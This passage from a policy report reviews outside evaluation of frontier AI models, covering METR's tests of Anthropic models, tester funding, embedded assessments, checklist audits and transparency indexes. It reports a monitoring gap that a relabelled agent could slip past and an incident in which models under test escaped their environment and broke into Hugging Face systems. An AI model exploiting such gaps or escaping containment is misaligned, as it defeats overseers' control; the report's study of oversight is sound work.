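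Reports scored fairly well on the limitations of the tests, averaging 1.30, and on what the tests covered, averaging 1.25. They averaged 0.35 for access and resources and only 0.15 for integrity, which includes how the organisation chose its testers, who paid them and whether they had conflicts of interest. Twelve reports gave some information about the testers' expertise, but only three described their backgrounds. None said what change to the model would make the findings out of date.

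The outside evaluators disclosed no more than the developers did. The three reports by METR all scored zero on integrity, as did the joint reports by the British and American government institutes. Only three reports scored above zero, two from Google and one from the AI company Cohere, and they mostly described contracts with the people hired to provide human baselines. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, so METR may have had good arrangements that it didn't describe.

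Staufer and colleagues also read 21 laws, standards and company policies. Only two called for reports to state what access and resources the testers had, and none of the six company policies did.

Nine months later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identified a wider gap, arguing that outsiders still had no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims were accurate, and that AI received less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts or food supply chains. The paper proposed audits of a company's practices as well as its products, with graded levels of assurance so that readers could distinguish a short check of one model from continuous verification.

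OpenAI named ARC as an outside tester in 2023 and still names its testers, so that practice has changed little. Anthropic's cards have changed more in the information they include alongside a tester's name.

### Three Mythos models in five months

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, METR tested whether each model could automate or greatly speed up AI research and development. METR published a summary of each test.

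| | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | API | API with visible reasoning, for 10 business days | API |
| Information from Anthropic | A small amount | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview | Some, including a questionnaire and a researcher interview |
| METR's own tests | 38 hard software tasks and an open-ended research task | A small number, including writing a research report | Mainly a contest in training a small language model quickly |
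| Payment | Not stated | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| Control of the text | Not stated | METR drafted, Anthropic could edit, METR approved | METR drafted, Anthropic could edit, METR approved |

METR (2026) hoped to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities quickly. If a model fails tasks that are easier than automating research, it presumably can't automate research. METR therefore gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR concluded that these tasks could not establish an upper limit.

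METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended task. The results also fitted the existing trend, and the little information Anthropic had shared supported the same conclusion. These are reasonable grounds, but much weaker evidence than a failed test. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

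By September METR had more information. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on material from Anthropic and on background trends, and used its own tests to complement them. This was probably the best use of ten working days, since no outside group could have rerun 212 benchmarks in that time. But it makes METR's agreement with Anthropic weaker evidence. Anthropic wrote in the card's summary that METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment", referring to Anthropic's view that AI was speeding up its research in line with current trends. Two organisations reading largely the same numbers are likely to agree, and if Anthropic had made a mistake in running the benchmarks, METR could easily have repeated it.

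Later that month, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, again with 10 business days of API access. It used five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Here too, METR warned that it had not tried to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment, though a reader who saw its name in the card might well have assumed that it had done both.

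The Mythos 5.2 summary gives METR's observations as of 23 September, but Anthropic didn't publish the card until 9 November. METR thought the model was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" but probably couldn't fully automate AI research. It had tested a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" in a later assessment. METR refers readers to that assessment, which draws on much more internal information, for its broader understanding of AI research at Anthropic. ARC had also worked on early versions of GPT-4. Testing early leaves time to act on the findings, but the developer then has to explain how the released model differs from the one tested.

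The AI Security Institute estimates that ten business days is long enough for a round of automated tests but not for the deepest work with experts. Some testers now get versions without safeguards, as the institute had asked. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the 2026 experiments with working inside the company, outside testers still did most of their testing by sending prompts to a version of the model through an API.

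The bigger improvement is in the information testers receive. When reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The published account of ARC's work on GPT-4 describes no comparable access.

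For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. It is the only outside test here that covers all four companies in the comparison, though it was a pilot and separate from the testing of any particular release.

### Specialist testers in the Astra card

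OpenAI relied on ARC to test GPT-4 for autonomous replication. For GPT-6 Astra, it used several specialists. Irregular ran simulated cyberattacks, SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of virology, and Apollo Research looked for misbehaviour such as falsified data labels.

SecureBio's test is useful because OpenAI ran the same questions. SecureBio left out the questions that Astra refused, and its score fell between OpenAI's two figures, one of which counted refusals as wrong and the other as right. This suggests that neither organisation made a serious error in running the test, though it can't show whether the questions measure danger well.

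The refusals also show that the model SecureBio tested had at least some of its safety training. That training may have made little difference on this test, since Astra scored far above the threshold. But if a model scored just below a threshold, an outside test in which it refused questions would be poor reassurance. OpenAI used a helpful-only version for some of its own biology tests and could give outside testers the same one.

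Outside testers' access has improved since 2023, but unevenly, and developers have partly adopted what the AI Security Institute defined as real access. Testers see more models and far more background material, and sometimes a version without safeguards. ARC lacked the ability to fine-tune, and the institute requested it, but METR did not mention it among the terms it described for Mythos 5.

### Who pays the testers

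*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, an average of a little over two per card.

The same few outside organisations appeared in several developers' cards, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. Funding was more concentrated than chance would produce, with a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplying much of it. Even when no funder is an AI company, three testers that depend on one foundation may share its assumptions about which risks are worth testing, and all three could lose their funding if its priorities change.

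The study could only map funding that evaluators and funders had disclosed, so there may be more ties to developers than it found. The 68% is a total for all 75 cards, so it doesn't show whether the internal share has risen or fallen since 2023. A count of evaluations is also a poor measure of their importance, because readers may learn more from a two-week investigation by METR than from a dozen routine internal benchmarks.

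Two developers that compete on the FrontierMath benchmark have paid Epoch AI, which created and runs it. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a client for developing the benchmark and for a later audit of its data, and Google DeepMind as a client for work including an evaluation of a mathematics system on the same benchmark. Epoch AI discloses these relationships so readers can take them into account, although it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

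METR, by contrast, wasn't paid for the later Mythos tests. But it says that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens are worth money, and early access is worth even more to an organisation whose purpose is to study the most advanced models. A developer can stop providing either, so METR would still have something to lose by annoying Anthropic.

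SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

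The disclosure supports the argument about closeness, but the published record is less damning. METR told readers that it couldn't put an upper limit on Mythos 5, and it publicised weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. An evaluator unwilling to criticise Anthropic would have left out both. The argument about power is harder to answer. If Anthropic ends the arrangement, METR can't insist on staying, however honest its staff are.

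*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes minimum conditions that third-party evaluators proposed for their own work in 2025, covering access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when a tester should step aside. Charnock and colleagues suggest further measures from banking and nuclear power, such as rotating inspectors and making them wait before working for a company they have inspected. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year. Strict rules would be hard to apply to AI because few people have the expertise, and excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer would leave hardly anyone to do the work.

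Under Anthropic's own criteria, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is less clear how Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture will fit that standard. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in models being fit to deploy. That doesn't make its future findings wrong, but evaluators' own rules are meant to limit such ties. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

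Independence has changed least of the four meanings. Developers and evaluators now write about it at length, and METR states its terms at the top of its summaries, which it didn't do in earlier reports. But the arrangement is much the same as in 2023, because the developer still chooses who tests its models and can choose someone else next time.

### Control over what testers publish

METR did some of its early work with developers under non-disclosure agreements. By late 2026, it was publishing its summaries for Anthropic's cards. Anthropic could edit these summaries, but METR had final approval.

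The right of approval means METR doesn't have to put its name to a statement it thinks is false, but readers still don't know what the first draft contained. They can't tell from the published summary whether Anthropic corrected a technical error, removed a trade secret or asked for softer wording. A sentence saying whether the edits changed any conclusion would remove most of the doubt without revealing anyone's secrets.

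METR already does something similar for its longer reports. The *Frontier Risk Report* states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. These statements let readers know how much of the argument they can check, even though they can't see what is missing.

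The same distinction applies to Anthropic's newest arrangement. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company would have no veto over METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, since Anthropic can have some of the report's contents removed but can't stop the report from appearing.

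That leaves more or less freedom depending on what counts as sensitive. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrowly defined right to redact, with the evaluator keeping editorial control and stating whether any redaction affects the conclusions. They also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings were published. An exit clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company veto any findings it disliked.

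Outside testers' freedom to publish has improved more clearly than their independence. METR can now publish unfavorable conclusions about Anthropic and tell readers when evidence is missing, but Anthropic still helps decide the wording of the summaries in its system cards. This part of third-party involvement is partly adopted, and the strongest terms apply to reports outside the cards.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

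An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. It is meant to address a weakness in every test discussed so far. A tester with access only to the model can find out what the model can do, but not whether the company would notice if it did something dangerous.

In the March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, METR's employee found that live monitoring covered only traffic that the system labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting could give an AI agent's traffic a different label and let it bypass monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Querying the model through an API would not have revealed it.

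Timing is another reason for outside testers to work inside AI companies. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain if developers accept the argument. The chronology still supports it, because a test just before release can't prevent an accident that happens months earlier.

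Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously and cover the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. A senior employee at the developer would be responsible for responding, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

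Companies may hesitate because evaluators who work in their offices will overhear things, including commercial secrets unrelated to the assessment. The evaluators' notes may also end up in court. An American court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. And while the arrangement is voluntary, a company can avoid the risk of embarrassment by keeping evaluators out. Charnock and colleagues propose supervised access, company laptops and agreed procedures for legal demands, but they accept that developers will have to bear much of the risk of embarrassment, because the evaluators are there to find problems.

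Another risk of long stays is that evaluators may come to see the company's staff as colleagues. Having people from the evaluators' own organisation who don't work at the company review their findings would help a little. Other industries accept this risk. American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and a permanent presence at the largest banks. But those inspectors are there by law, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

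*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Major companies had promised to let evaluators in, and Brookings asked how to make sure that the results would be useful. Evaluators can work on site and still learn little, and the investigation of the Hugging Face incident comes close to being an example. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to delegate substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They did learn things that no outsider could have, partly by asking OpenAI for more complete records when the first set proved inadequate. But a reader who knew only that two independent groups had worked on site would have overestimated how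 much they could check.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Embedded work is especially hard to repeat, because another laboratory can't rerun an inspection of Anthropic's monitoring systems the way it can rerun a public benchmark. The nearest substitute is to let a second evaluator inspect the same system, or to have the first one publish its methods in enough detail for critics to find fault with them. So an access agreement counts as better evaluation only if it leads to findings that someone outside the company can examine.

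Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It argued that it couldn't publish some information relevant to its safety work because it would help malicious users or competitors, but that evaluators could examine it and report their conclusions. Six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and internal tools, up from one person for three weeks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and OpenAI's chief executive has promised evaluators similar access.

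Anthropic admitted in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. The system cards don't yet show how well the arrangement works. METR's section in the Mythos 5.2 card, the latest in the comparison, records observations made three weeks before the October announcement and draws on API access and information that Anthropic chose to provide.

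## What outside audits and indexes found across developers

A checklist audit depends less on personal judgment than a single critic's reading. The auditors split a broad request, such as "explain how you tested the model", into narrow questions, write rules for what counts as an answer, and apply every question to every report. Ideally, two people score each report separately and then compare answers. A checklist will miss a fault that nobody thought to ask about, but it can show whether a known fault is common.

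In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published a checklist for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological danger, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 questions fall into six groups: the threat, how the testers built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's score, the score to compare it with, and the interpretation. Some questions are alternatives that depend on whether people or a model did the grading and whether the test has human scores for comparison. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23 questions.

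Many of these questions repeat the calls made in 2024. Under STREAM, companies should report the number of test questions, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, the state of the safeguards and the result that would count as dangerous. They should also report details that the earlier calls barely mentioned, such as a sample question with an answer, how often the graders agreed, how long the company had to interpret the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant.

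STREAM also lets developers leave out details that might help an attacker. They can instead show those details to an independent organisation, such as a government institute, and print that organisation's statement in the public report. This would address the concern that publishing settings could enable misuse, without asking readers to trust the developer alone.

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM assesses only how developers report a test. A developer could get full marks for thoroughly documenting a test that measures the wrong ability.

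### Three biology reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three auditors had helped write the checklist, so they knew what each question meant, but they were also judging the reports by their own idea of a good report.

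For most tests, two of the three reviewers worked separately. Each looked for the passage, table or chart that answered a question, gave a verdict of satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and recorded the reason. A verdict of partially satisfied required every item on a minimum list, and satisfied required most or all of a longer list. Only one reviewer did the initial review of the Gemini report, for lack of time. All three then met to discuss the verdicts and settled a few by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the verdicts.

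| Report | Test | STREAM criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, a biology research benchmark | 11 of 23 (its best) | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions; questions on weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 each (its best) | 26% |
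| Best practice found anywhere | All tests in the three reports | 16 of 23 | 70% |

The last row is a composite in which Reed and colleagues took the best verdict that any test in any report had earned on each criterion. At least one test partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and eight of those were fully met by at least one test. No report even partly met the other seven. The gap between the composite and the individual tests is the audit's most useful result, because it means that one developer or another had already found a way to publish many of the missing details.

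Google, for example, labelled the confidence intervals on its virology results but left out the scores of human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no labelled confidence intervals. None of them had a good reason for the omission, since the experts' scores were in the benchmark's own paper and anyone who can report a score can usually calculate an interval for it.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests but left out human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. That is much more worrying than a modest gain over last year's model. However, the experts had answered the virology test in a harder format, so the comparison favors Gemini on that test. OpenAI had a similar problem with the answer format of its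 own virology test, although it explained very clearly how it had changed the format of another test, on laboratory protocols.

Reed and colleagues highlighted three of the seven criteria that no report met, one of which was providing a sample question. Anthropic had given Opus 4 a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the pathogen's name blacked out, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study.

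The auditors also asked for a full account of elicitation and a statement of what results would have led the company to a different conclusion. For the latter, they would have accepted an indicative set of results that the company could revise, rather than a binding rule. OpenAI had such scores for internal use, and Anthropic did not explain how its thresholds for single tests would combine into a verdict.

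All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM was published in August, so the audit is a baseline and can't show whether the checklist changed anything. But the reports came after all four earlier calls. About fifteen months after Apollo Research asked testers to explain their elicitation, three of the most forthcoming companies had not fully done so for any biology benchmark.

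The audit has no scores for reports from 2023, so it can't show how much developers' reporting had improved by 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time. They chose these three reports partly because the three were among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published no report on their flagship model or too little to score.

### STREAM applied to one test from 2026

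STREAM's questions are public, so anyone can apply them to a newer card. The table applies nine of them to Anthropic's RNA-design test, using what Anthropic published about it in its cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The verdicts are informal and cover only some of the questions, no second scorer checked them, and Anthropic was not asked to comment, so they do not produce a score comparable to those from 2025.

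| STREAM question | What Anthropic published | Informal verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What threat does the test bear on? | A team using the model in place of scarce experts to make a new weapon | Met |
| What result would matter? | Beating three-quarters of the human participants, then beating the best one | Met |
| Is there a sample item? | No, the sequences are private | Not met |
| Which version took the test? | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version | Met |
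| Which safeguards were on? | None for the helpful-only version | Met |
| How did the testers elicit the ability? | A minimal prompt, Python libraries, a graphics processor, two hours and a million tokens | Largely met |
| How uncertain is the score? | Eight attempts, each one plotted | At least partly met |
| Whom does the model compete with? | 57 specialists | At least partly met |
| What would overturn the conclusion? | No combination of results | Not met |

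The elicitation row shows the clearest advance. None of the 2025 reports met that criterion, but here Anthropic discloses the tools, time and budget. The exact prompt is still missing, which might keep it from getting full credit. The last row shows less progress, since passing the first mark did not change Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

This is one of the best-documented biology tests of 2026, so it shows what a leading developer can do rather than what is typical. OpenAI's 60 laboratory questions for GPT-6 Astra would rate much worse on elicitation, because OpenAI didn't state the methods or the budget. They would rate better than OpenAI's 2025 tests on stating which result would matter, because OpenAI now publishes the score that would cause concern.

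### The transparency index, 2023 to 2025

Researchers from Stanford and other universities have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It gives a company one point for each of 100 possible disclosures it makes. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

Those totals are a poor guide to evaluation, because most of the points cover other matters, such as training data, electricity use and privacy policies. The questions and the list of companies also changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) introduced 55 new items out of 100 and left only nine unchanged.

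The first two editions are the fairest to compare because they used the same 100 items. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gives the change for eight companies that appeared in both. The table shows the items on capabilities and on risks, which include descriptions and demonstrations as well as test results.

| Company | Capability items, 2023 to 2024 | Risk items, 2023 to 2024 |
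|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +20 points | +57 points |
| Google | 0 | +14 |
| Meta | +40 | +14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all eight | about +22 | about +32 |

This is real improvement, and it went beyond the leading companies. Amazon, which started near the bottom, gained 60 points on capabilities and 43 on risks. However, the four calls can't have contributed much, because the companies wrote their submissions in February 2024, within weeks of the first call. Part of the rise also came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked the companies to fill in a form, and the companies disclosed things there that they had never published before, so a company could gain points without improving its system card.

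Changes after 2024 are harder to trace. The average score for capability items fell from 89% to 40% in 2025, but mostly because the researchers made the requirements stricter. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored companies on whether outsiders could reproduce their evaluations, but had no clear standard for deciding. In 2025 a company had to publish its code and prompts to get the point. The 2025 scores for individual items are more useful than the average.

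| Disclosure | Companies that made it in 2025, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, published with the release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published with the release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| Names of outside parties contracted to test for risks | 5 |
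| Evidence that safety training worked | 3 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |

The 40% average for capabilities comes from four items: the first three rows of the table and a list of the abilities that the company had deliberately trained. Of the 13 companies, 12 earned the point for the first row, two for the second, none for the third and seven for the list, or 21 points out of a possible 52. The first row is the item closest to the old idea of "publishing your results". Nearly all the companies therefore still published scores, but most didn't publish what a reader needs to check them.

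Wan and colleagues attribute the difference between 12 companies and four to incentives, because good capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could help someone sue the company. The risk item counts only results released with the model, so a company can test carefully and still fail to earn the point if it publishes late or keeps the results private.

Of the four developers compared throughout this report, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned three of the five points for risk disclosures, and Google and Meta each earned one. For safeguards trained into the model, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned four of five points, Google two and Meta none. IBM earned all five points for risk disclosures, which shows that the items are achievable. But IBM's models are less capable, and it sells them to businesses that ask for this kind of assurance, so its example doesn't prove that a frontier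 developer could do the same without drawbacks.

Meta is the clearest case of a developer publishing less about its evaluations than it had before. It reported confidence intervals for Llama 3 in 2024, but released Llama 4 in 2025 with benchmark scores and no technical report.

These scores involve some judgement. In 2025, two researchers separately scored each of 1,300 items and disagreed on 138, about one in nine, before discussing them. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into replying. After seeing their first scores, the companies clarified or added information and gained almost ten points on average. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own submissions, while the researchers wrote Anthropic's, so if anything the comparison understates Anthropic's lead.

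### Grades for risk assessment in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on quality as well as disclosure. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts read a file of evidence on each of nine companies and gave grades from A to F. The overall grade covers topics as varied as whistleblowing and military contracts. It also includes whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, which is unrelated to how well the company tests its models.

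Only one of the six domains, risk assessment, is mostly about evaluation. Its six items are dangerous-capability tests, elicitation for those tests, uplift trials with people, independent review of the tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting vulnerabilities.

| Company | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Anthropic | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ |
| Meta | D+ |
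| xAI | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F |
| DeepSeek | F |
| Mistral | F |
| Z.ai | F |

OpenAI ranked first among the developers graded C+ because it ran a broader set of tests and had more varied outside testing. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. It found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including no data on AI research, and no procedure for how crossing a threshold would affect a release.

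Converted back to points, the nine letter grades average about 1.0, a D, and the median is a D-. Three companies are well ahead of the rest, but the experts gave their work only a C+.

The grades are harder to check than points on a checklist. Each expert decided how much weight to give each item, and the institute publishes only the averages, so a company's grade could change because a different expert joined the panel. It helps that the institute carried over 35 of its 37 items from the previous edition. The two new ones concern harms and military use. But the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic released Opus 5 and OpenAI released Astra, so the grades don't cover the cards for those models.

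Google did much better in these grades than in the transparency index, where it had earned one point in five on risks. It may have published more in between, as its fuller safety reports of 2026 suggest. The experts may also have given it credit for careful work that a point for publishing results on release day would not capture. The index measures how open a company is, while the grades reflect whether informed people trust its tests, and neither replaces reading the card.

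### Settings missing from 100,000 results

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined published results on a much larger scale but in much less depth. The researchers built a database of 101,843 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations, including developers, leaderboards and independent testers. They used software to check each record for the information a reader would need.

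The minimum for repeating an ordinary question-and-answer test was the temperature and the maximum answer length. For a test in which the model acts as an agent, the minimum also included the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The plan and the limits were both missing for every agent test.

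That last figure is the most serious because budgets and tools matter most in agent tests, as the AI Security Institute's simulated networks showed. A score from such a test, published without the token limit, could come from a weak model given many tokens or a strong one given very few.

Ghosh and colleagues also found 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had reported the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained only 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none. The comparison is useful because it holds the model and the benchmark constant.

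Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores often disagreed, differing by more than the researchers' 5% limit in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because the limit is the same for every benchmark and does not account for sampling error.

Developers were most often the only source for agent tests (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rarely for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The low safety figure is consistent with the study of funders presented at ICML, in which about two-thirds of the evaluations cited in system cards were internal, because the two count different things. Many safety benchmarks in the database are public tests that anyone can run, whereas the biology and cyber tests in system cards are often private and so never get a second source.

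The database's headline figure makes reporting look worse than it is in the cards themselves, because much of the data comes from leaderboards and from software that converts test records into a common format. If a developer explains a setting in the text of a 200-page document, it may never reach the database. For example, a person would find Anthropic's two-hour limit on the RNA test, but a converter could miss it. The 96.5% is therefore best read as a measure of how often scores appear without their settings, which is what matters to someone comparing models on a public leaderboard.

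Benchmark documentation was also sparse. Ghosh and colleagues checked for 28 items that should accompany a benchmark, such as what it measures, its purpose and its known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of them. Nearly every record gave a score and the type of score, but none linked to a plan written in advance, a practice the AI Security Institute had recommended in 2024.

### Long cards, short cards and missing cards

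In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within about a week. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, tried to compare the documents that came with such releases. They collected 22 cards containing roughly 476,000 words, an average of about 21,600. The system cards among them averaged 30,700. Anthropic's were the longest on average. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the website that grew out of the project, lists the Astra card at 28,000 words, the longest of OpenAI's.

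The documents also differ in focus, with some mostly reporting benchmark scores and others giving much more space to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. The number of tests with numerical results ranges from a handful to dozens. When two companies report the same benchmark, they may run it differently, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with ExploitBench. Campsie and colleagues don't think such differences are always a fault, since a company may write its own test because the public ones no longer measure what it is worried about. But two thoroughly documented models may have very few scores that a reader can compare.

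Of the developers, Google relies least on a single card, since it publishes much of its safety evidence in separate reports, such as the long one for Gemini 4 Argon.

xAI has started to catch up. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. A longer card is real progress for a company that had published so little, though the length alone doesn't settle whether xAI has filled the holes that the Future of Life Institute's experts found in its tests a few months earlier.

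Free Systems' collection includes one model each from DeepSeek (V4-Pro) and Moonshot (Kimi K3), two Chinese developers whose models are among the best with public weights. It includes nine from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic. The collectors chose what to include, so these counts are only a rough sign of how much each company publishes. The experts gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment, which is stronger evidence, and noted that it had no published safety framework.

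Outside testing does little to fill that gap. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for METR's estimates of how long a task each system in a sample of 62 important systems could complete. METR's estimates covered 26 of the 27 closed models and none of the 35 with public weights. The sample doesn't include every important system, and anyone with enough hardware can test a model with public weights without asking the developer. But a developer can't recall such a model once people have downloaded it, so the lack of a careful assessment before release is harder to remedy.

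A leading company can also release a model that its system card doesn't cover. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, the version for harder problems. A reader who searched for "the GPT-5.4 system card" might have assumed that it applied to both.

If the two versions share most of their training, many of the results probably carry over, including those on how the model behaves. The dangerous-capability results are less likely to carry over, because a version that uses more computing power on each problem may succeed where the other fails. Those results would then be a lower bound for Pro, and readers could not tell how much more capable Pro was. OpenAI could have supplied most of the missing information in a few paragraphs on which tests it had and had not repeated.

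Together, these sources support the claim that the leading developers have improved, but not that the average developer has. Anthropic and OpenAI publish far more about their tests than they did in 2023, and more on points such as budgets and thresholds than they did in early 2025. The average company in the transparency index improved between 2023 and 2024. Since then, the questions have become harder and companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI have joined the list, so later averages can't be properly compared with earlier ones. The results for individual years are discouraging, with only four of 13 companies publishing risk results with their models in 2025 and five of nine getting a D- or an F for risk assessment in mid-2026.

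### Reasons to expect worse cards

The leaders may not keep improving either. One reason is that companies will increasingly have AI systems write the cards. This is risky while the systems' drafts look fine but contain mistakes that a tired employee won't catch. People did the work themselves when the systems were obviously bad at it, and relying on the systems will do no harm once they are very good.

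The pace of the work adds other pressures. Companies that release models more often have less time to test the final version, so they test an earlier one. Readers also have less time: Free Systems lists seven Anthropic models released between April and September 2026, and by the time someone has read one model's card carefully, the next model may already be out. As AI speeds up research inside the companies, more of the evidence about risk will also be commercially valuable, and the companies will be less willing to publish it.

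The most worrying pressure is the incentive to mislead. When models were weak, a company lost little by describing their dangers frankly. If a card showed that a model was close to being uncontrollable, the government might step in, employees might object and customers might leave. The company would then have the strongest reason to play down the evidence just when outsiders most needed it.

Several forces push the other way. AI systems can repeat experiments cheaply and read every transcript, whereas people could read only a sample. Companies have more reason to be careful with documents that governments now read closely, and journalists, regulators and rivals have more reason to look for mistakes in them.

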